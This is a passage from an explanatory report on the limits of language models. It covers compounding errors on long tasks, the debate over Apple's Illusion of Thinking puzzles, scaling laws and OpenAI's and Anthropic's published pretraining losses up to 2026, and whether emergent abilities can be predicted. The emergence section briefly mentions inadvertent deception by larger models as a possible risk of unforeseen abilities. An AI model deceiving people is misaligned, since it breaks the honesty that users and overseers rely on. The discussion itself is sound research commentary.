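Accuracy sometimes falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. A test by He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the rotation task in words, with a table showing what each rotation does. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time on four rotations, 29% on eight and at most 7.5% on twelve. If the error rate per rotation had been constant, the 62% on four would have become 38% on eight and 24% on twelve. But the tiny networks that the same researchers had trained for this task made no errors over 128 rotations. Both kinds of network generate one token after another, so sequential generation cannot be what makes the large model unreliable.

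One possible reason for the faster decline is that a model's mistakes stay in its input. In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues published a test in which models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total, so planning and knowledge played no part. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier output contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect but does not fit it to data. If the error rate starts at q and earlier errors add to it in proportion to a constant c, then at step t it is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 0.1% and c at 1%, the error rate reaches 14% by step 500.

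METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could succeed half the time on software tasks of around 50 minutes, and that the length AI systems could manage at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord found that the results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. By early 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above ten hours, with a very wide margin of error.

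On Ord's model, a system with a 50-minute horizon completes a 500-minute task about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a ten-hour horizon completes it more than half the time. Longer tasks are still less likely to succeed, as LeCun said, but the error rate fell more than tenfold in about a year while the models still wrote one token at a time. Nothing in the formula implies that the rate will stop falling at any particular level, so it does not support the claim that the problem needs a major redesign.

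### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sikka and Sikka supported their view of reasoning models with *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Samy Bengio and colleagues at Apple. The Apple researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, and used a simulator to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured counters, restacking blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

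Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi reliably with a few disks and essentially never with ten. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Giving the models the solution procedure hardly helped.

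Compounding errors can explain much of this. With ten disks, Claude often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake, which suggests an error rate near 1% per move. At that rate a model would solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and ten disks (1,023 moves) 0.003% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse when the score depends on a perfect list of moves. Including a procedure in the prompt would not prevent slips in carrying it out. The shorter chains of thought and the results on the river puzzle, where Claude went wrong within about five moves, need some other explanation.

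Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and named the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were widely repeated. The first was that the models reached their output limit before they could finish writing their answers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000. The objection is right for 13 disks or more but does not explain the failure at ten. The second was that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. That was an error in the test, but models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

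Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and the programs they wrote were correct. Other researchers gave a model tools for a puzzle it had labeled impossible when it could only write text, and it solved that puzzle and much harder versions. These results show that the models could recall or find the procedure, but not that a model can carry out thousands of moves without a mistake.

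Researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas tested that in November 2025 with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They split the work so that each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced one move from the current position. Several independent calls voted on each move, and the system finished without an error. If errors are independent, each call is wrong 1% of the time, and the system accepts a move only when it leads by four votes, the chance of any error in a million moves is about 1%. The researchers had supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model could work these out. But it does show that a process built from an unreliable language model can complete a task of this length.

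### Which limits remain

If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, the one-pass limit applies to any transformer that makes a fixed number of passes, however well its developers train it. He and colleagues extend the result to models that answer without writing anything first, models that do a fixed number of reasoning steps internally, and diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over a fixed number of rounds. The limit also applies to a checker that reads another model's reasoning in a single pass. Such a checker can verify a calculation in which each line follows simply from a few earlier ones, but not a line that depends on a long calculation left unwritten. Catching 99% of errors, as in the example above, may therefore require a checker that can write out its own reasoning or run a program.

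A model with a chain of thought can go beyond that limit, but only if the chain is long enough. When He and colleagues trained networks to output the orientation only after every second rotation, or less often, the networks did no better than guessing. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is enough in theory but may require too much computation in practice.

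A model that can run programs still faces the limits of computers in general. For example, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. And if P ≠ NP, no efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

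## Whether scaling will stop working

Language models have improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. No theorem establishes whether this can continue. People who expect it to continue usually cite a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and training data, while those who expect it to stop cite the limited supply of text, the rising cost, or signs that newer models have improved less than older ones. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own measurements going back to GPT-3.5, which let readers check some of these arguments.

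### The formula

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over every token in a sample gives the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

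Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their measurements: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because the same words can continue in many ways and no model could always predict which. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

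The first row of the table is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built using these results. Each later row has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the row above. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so each later row needs about a hundred times as much as the one before.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with E = 1.69 |
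|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by only 0.12, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 16%. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by another 0.06. These improvements look small, but they don't show how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's abilities.

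### What the curve leaves open

The formula has made at least one good prediction beyond the data it was fitted to. It gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. It gives a lower loss for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and needed about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla was several times larger than any model used in the fit, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

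That success is some reason to trust the formula a little way past its data, but not to think that loss will keep falling indefinitely, because a formula of this shape falls indefinitely whatever constants go into it. If loss stopped falling at a hundred times Chinchilla's size, the 400 small models would still have had the same losses, and the curve fitted to them would have kept falling past that point.

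The curve is no better as evidence that scaling will stop. It flattens gradually from the start, so returns were already diminishing during the years when models improved most. The position of the floor is also uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data recovered from the original paper's charts, E came out at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The original constants give the 700-billion-parameter model in the table a loss of 1.81, which is impossible under the new ones because it is below the floor.

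The constants also apply to one training method and one collection of text, and developers change both. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public text collections and published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Models trained on the 2025 text needed 12 times less computing power to reach the same benchmark score as models trained on the 2019 text. The 2025 recipe reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. If the two reductions multiply, the total is about 44-fold, nearly half of the hundredfold step in the table, without a larger budget. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, almost 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help large models less.

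### A theory of the exponent

Until recently, nobody could derive the exponents in such formulas for real language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text.

The correlation between tokens in a text weakens with distance, falling roughly as n⁻ᶜ for tokens n places apart, where c is a constant. The next token also becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text, but each additional token helps less. With n previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n⁻ᵍ, where g is another constant.

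A model that learns from P tokens sees these correlations through random noise of about 1/√P. It can use a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the greatest distance n* at which earlier tokens help is given by

n*⁻ᶜ = P^(−1/2), and therefore n* = P^(1/(2c))

Putting n* into the second property gives the loss above its minimum, which is proportional to

P^(−g/(2c))

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use words further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured g as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They then trained small transformers on each collection, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rate, although the researchers had not adjusted any constant to fit the results.

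The derivation explains the slope under certain conditions, so extrapolating the curve assumes that those conditions persist. Both properties of text must hold at longer distances than anyone has tested. The model must also learn quickly how to use the words within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect of deep networks but not of shallow ones. Finally, n* must stay well below the length of text that the model can read at once. Beyond that length, extra data cannot extend the model's reach, and the loss levels off. Developers could raise this limit by building a model that reads longer texts.

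### Reasons to expect a limit

The most concrete argument for a limit is that the supply of text is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032.

In Hoffmann's formula, 300 trillion tokens would reduce the loss from limited data to 0.036, so most of the possible gain would come before the text ran out. A developer who matched that much text with a model of the most economical size for training would need about 15 trillion parameters and 46,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla, and would probably run out of money before text. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them for longer. Patel and Han put the amount of data at up to 100 times what would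 be most economical for training alone. That would be 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, and 300 trillion tokens would then be enough for a model of only 150 billion parameters.

The shortage is a serious possibility, but it would stop scaling only if nothing could replace new human text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text up to four times with almost the same benefit as from new text, after which the benefit fades. Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They say pretraining progress would stall if it worked badly, but that they have no particular reason to think it does.

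In late 2024, several reports suggested that scaling had already reached a limit. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to such claims by saying "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

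A month later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Someone could give that answer and still expect loss to follow Hoffmann's curve for another decade, so the figure doesn't show that scaling was failing, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The answers also depend on what each person counted as a current approach, since the first reasoning models were only a few months old.

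### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress in prediction the key to understanding advances in AI. He published the company's figures because he wants developers to use loss when setting shared safety limits. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training.

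GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 later began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The losses are much lower than Hoffmann's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two sets cannot be compared directly.

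Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss changed little between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The exception among the models OpenAI released over those years was GPT-4.5, which had prompted the reports that scaling had hit a wall. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later.

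Making the model bigger had therefore lowered its loss, but the model was expensive to run. OpenAI charged outside developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and stopped offering them GPT-4.5 within months. Reporters were probably right that people inside the company were disappointed, but a model can be disappointing because it costs too much for what it adds, even if the scaling law holds exactly.

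A chart of loss against date would show a flat line if scaling had stopped working or if OpenAI had stopped scaling. A scaling law doesn't predict how loss changes with date, so Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that plot, the plateau is almost no evidence about whether the law failed.

### Progress without lower loss

The models of those years improved a great deal anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single capability score, which rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 score about 129 and 147, although their pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scores 138, below o3.

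Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, the model attempts problems, and a program or another model grades the results. Training then makes highly graded kinds of output more likely. Pretraining loss measures the model before this stage, so it doesn't reflect whatever the stage adds.

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that developers also began to use more computing power on each answer at that time, so reinforcement learning was not the only change. One of the four measures in that analysis shows no acceleration. It comes from a coding test in which models have five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has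 not concentrated on.

Models that anyone can download allow a more direct estimate, because outsiders can measure their losses. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. The plausible range is 35% to 75% of the overall rate, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or web pages. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a complete halt in pretraining progress would slow AI progress by about half.

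### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, according to two straight lines METR researchers fitted to the data, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The second line covers less than a year and is fitted to only some of the 13 models.

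Hoffmann's formula doesn't predict a break like this. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year. Either OpenAI's training runs suddenly became much larger, or its methods or data became much better, or the measurement is misleading.

One suggestion is that AI had begun to speed up the research, since by 2026 models could write and test much of its code. The timing fits, but many other things changed at OpenAI in the same months. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but this forecast doesn't describe what had already happened.

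In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It holds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. When the company fixed its problems, the gains from all of this arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

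People have mistaken one company's delay for a general change before. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited coding agents for the second change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger asks why it could not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. Agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up, so a change of this size can happen without them.

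Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions that the figures may not allow for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. If each new token covers 5% more text, a model that predicts the text equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher. At GPT-4's level, this would add 0.045, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. This error would make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the break after it, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

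The newer models may also have trained on more code, which would make them improve faster on OpenAI's sample than on other kinds of text. Raschka expects some future gains to come from simple decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own losses. They come from a different sample of text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared with OpenAI's, not the levels. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

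This is better evidence about the plateau than anything in OpenAI's data. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off as well. The comparison also favours gw's explanation of the fall in 2026, which is that OpenAI had a backlog. Both companies had capable coding agents, so if agents were the main cause, the breaks should be similar in size, whereas a backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharper break there. But the comparison covers only two companies over less than a year, and agents may have helped somewhat at both, since Anthropic also had a smaller acceleration. If the cause was a backlog, its effect should end when the backlog runs out, whereas the help that AI gives to research should grow as models improve.

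The faster fall in loss has not yet made models improve faster on combined benchmark scores. Techkoll reports no break in trend in early 2026 on either Epoch AI's index or METR's own. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by 5.4 points in 133 days, or about 15 points a year, almost the same rate as before. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering, and that improvements in this skill raised scores during the years when loss hardly changed. They offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than METR's reports.

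Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and first author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, draws a similar distinction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

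### What each side got right

The plateau reported in 2024 was real at OpenAI, whose main models did not get much better at prediction for almost three years, and whose much larger GPT-4.5 improved too little to justify its cost. But those who reported it were wrong to treat one company's results as a limit of the method, and pretraining as the only source of progress. The warning about running out of text was reasonable, since the supply is finite and better data has been a large part of past gains. The losses of 2026 show that this limit had not yet stopped progress, but not which substitutes for new human text made the difference, if any did.

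Altman was right that there was no wall in 2024, and people who expected AI to keep improving were right too. But those who relied on the pretraining curve were right for the wrong reason, because most of OpenAI's progress over the next year came from a kind of training that the curve does not describe. The fall in loss in 2026 supports them better, because it would have been very unlikely if GPT-4's loss had been close to the lowest anyone could reach.

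They can learn little from it about how much further loss can fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a safety measure. Every loss published so far on OpenAI's sample of code is consistent with a floor at either 0.70 or 0.40. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, so the higher floor, at least, should not take long to test.

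## Emergent abilities and whether they can be predicted

Even with a correct forecast of a model's loss, researchers cannot tell which tasks it will be able to do. Loss tends to fall gradually as models grow, but scores on some tests stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Some people concluded that dangerous abilities could appear without warning, and others that models will gain whatever abilities they still lack with more scale.

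Whether a change is abrupt, whether anyone can predict it, and whether anything explains it are separate questions that can have different answers, though people who argue about emergence often confuse them. Water freezes abruptly, and people could predict the temperature at which it freezes long before they knew about molecules. Researchers likewise used scaling laws to predict loss for years before anyone derived an exponent from theory.

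### The arithmetic curve

Wei and colleagues collected results others had published for five families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Their main examples were eight tests, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models saw at most a few solved examples in the prompt and had no extra training for the tests.

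One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then began to rise at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA's scores began to rise only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition alone: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve connects only two data points.

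The same ability can appear at different model sizes. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. In one early study, training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters.

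### What people inferred from it

Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models still failed "prime candidates for future emergence". They supported this with results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change, so GPT-3's failure had been poor evidence that the design could not do the task.

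However, this is only one case, and Wei and colleagues chose it because the ability emerged. They also listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest models still did no better than chance, and said that some abilities might never emerge. A year later, Wei was more confident, writing in a blog post that people could expect further scaling to bring out more emergent abilities.

The same curves are the basis for an argument that larger models could be dangerous. Small models may give no sign of what a larger one will do, and nobody has tested a model on every possible task, so a larger model might turn out to be good at something harmful before anyone thinks to check. Wei and colleagues mentioned inadvertent deception among the possible risks. In a 2023 open letter, more than a thousand people called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models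 with emergent capabilities".

Both inferences rely on the idea that a score near zero is little help in predicting what the next model can do. If so, the score gives people no reason to feel reassured if they fear an ability or discouraged if they want it. But it also doesn't show that the ability will appear.

### An all-or-nothing score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, errors are independent, and the answer earns a point only if all ten are right. The chance of a point is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power, as in LeCun's formula for compounding errors.

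| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets half its tokens right would score exactly zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

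The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition curve less dramatic. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The improvement is still large, but it starts from about 22% instead of near zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct each answer. Under this scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They then returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

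Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point only if the model's top choice is right. These are also two of the most common ways of scoring BIG-Bench tasks, which weakens the evidence that the metrics cause the apparent emergence. As a better test, they rescored the same tasks for LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

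The Brier score can improve without any gain in ability, though. A model that assigns all its probability to one of four options at random is right 25% of the time, and its average Brier score, summed over the options, is 1.5 (lower is better). If the only change is that it spreads its probability evenly, the score falls to 0.75, but its answers are still no better than chance. A smooth curve of Brier scores may therefore partly reflect models becoming less overconfident.

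Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models. One kind of network got gradually better at reconstructing pictures as its size increased. When they counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that harsh scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. They state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

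In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer went further, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". This would follow only if people knew beforehand which smooth measure to watch and how to use it to forecast what the system could do.

### Wei's answer

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need an exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and not very useful. So a model can become useful quite suddenly even if its accuracy per token has been rising steadily.

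Wei also pointed out that some tasks have no smooth measure, or at least none that anyone had found. When models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, even their loss on the correct answers has a sharp bend. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit all rise steeply at the same model size.

Wei's objection about prediction matters most here. He and his colleagues had already found in 2022 that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise. A forecaster has to choose a measure, extrapolate it to a larger model and convert the result into a score, all before anyone trains that model. Someone who finds a smooth measure afterwards doesn't have to choose it in advance, and has no need to extrapolate or convert it because the larger model's score is already known. In 2023 Wei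 knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores in advance this way.

The ten-token example shows why the conversion is difficult. If a forecaster predicts 90% accuracy per token and the true figure turns out to be 95%, the prediction is off by 5 points. The resulting forecast for the whole answer is 35% instead of 60%, which is off by 25 points.

### How abrupt the changes are

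In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave 12 tests to copies of the models saved during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in both languages), all the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

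For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This probability showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the threshold. Beyond it, the scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 is specific to this mixture of text, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's losses.

If people knew the loss threshold in advance, it would be a useful warning, because scaling laws predict fairly well what loss a model will reach. But Du and colleagues located the threshold using models that had already passed it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss.

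Chance also affects the size at which an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained hundreds of models with different random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that mostly failed. The proportion that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive, so they will see a jump at the first size where a run happens to succeed.

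The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in an existing model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and others scored near zero. All the copies of a model three times as large learned to give valid answers.

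*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them. One model can acquire an ability abruptly even when the average over many models changes slowly.

### What happens inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of such changes in Pythia, a set of small public models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has started to repeat. The probability the model assigned to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

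At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads changed. Before the jump, they drew almost equally on all the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one drew mainly on the previous token and another on the token that the model had to copy. Baherwani and colleagues then put the later attention patterns into the earlier copy of the model and recovered most of the ability, both for this task and for three others. This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average and failed less often, which would explain why the ability seems to depend on size.

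Knowing the mechanism behind an ability can also give warning that the ability is about to emerge. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that were identical except for their random seeds. The order in which they formed an attention head for the previous token predicted almost perfectly the order in which they learned to continue repeated patterns (a rank correlation of 0.977). The typical warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. But in an artificial language where that head was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability, while a stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave none. The method requires knowing the mechanism in advance, which so far is realistic only for simple abilities in small models.

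Krakauer and colleagues think "emergence" should refer to this kind of internal change, not to surprising scores. In physics, a fluid has emergent properties because we can predict its behaviour from pressure and flow without tracking the molecules, and nothing has to happen suddenly. A computer program may start working only when the programmer writes its last line, but that abrupt improvement is not emergence. On this view, a language model has an emergent ability if it has formed a simpler internal description of its task and uses it, and nobody can establish this from a benchmark alone.

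No theory yet predicts which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which need a qualitative change inside the network. Like most gaps in AI theory, this one is little evidence for or against a capability being possible.

### How well people can predict scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple formula based on loss. Scores followed it on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

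The 39% applies to one type of formula in one set of experiments, and is not the share of abilities that people can foresee. Lourie and colleagues found that details of the set-up could change the result. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

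Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 30% to 40%, but raises that of one wrong option to 45%, still gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change too.

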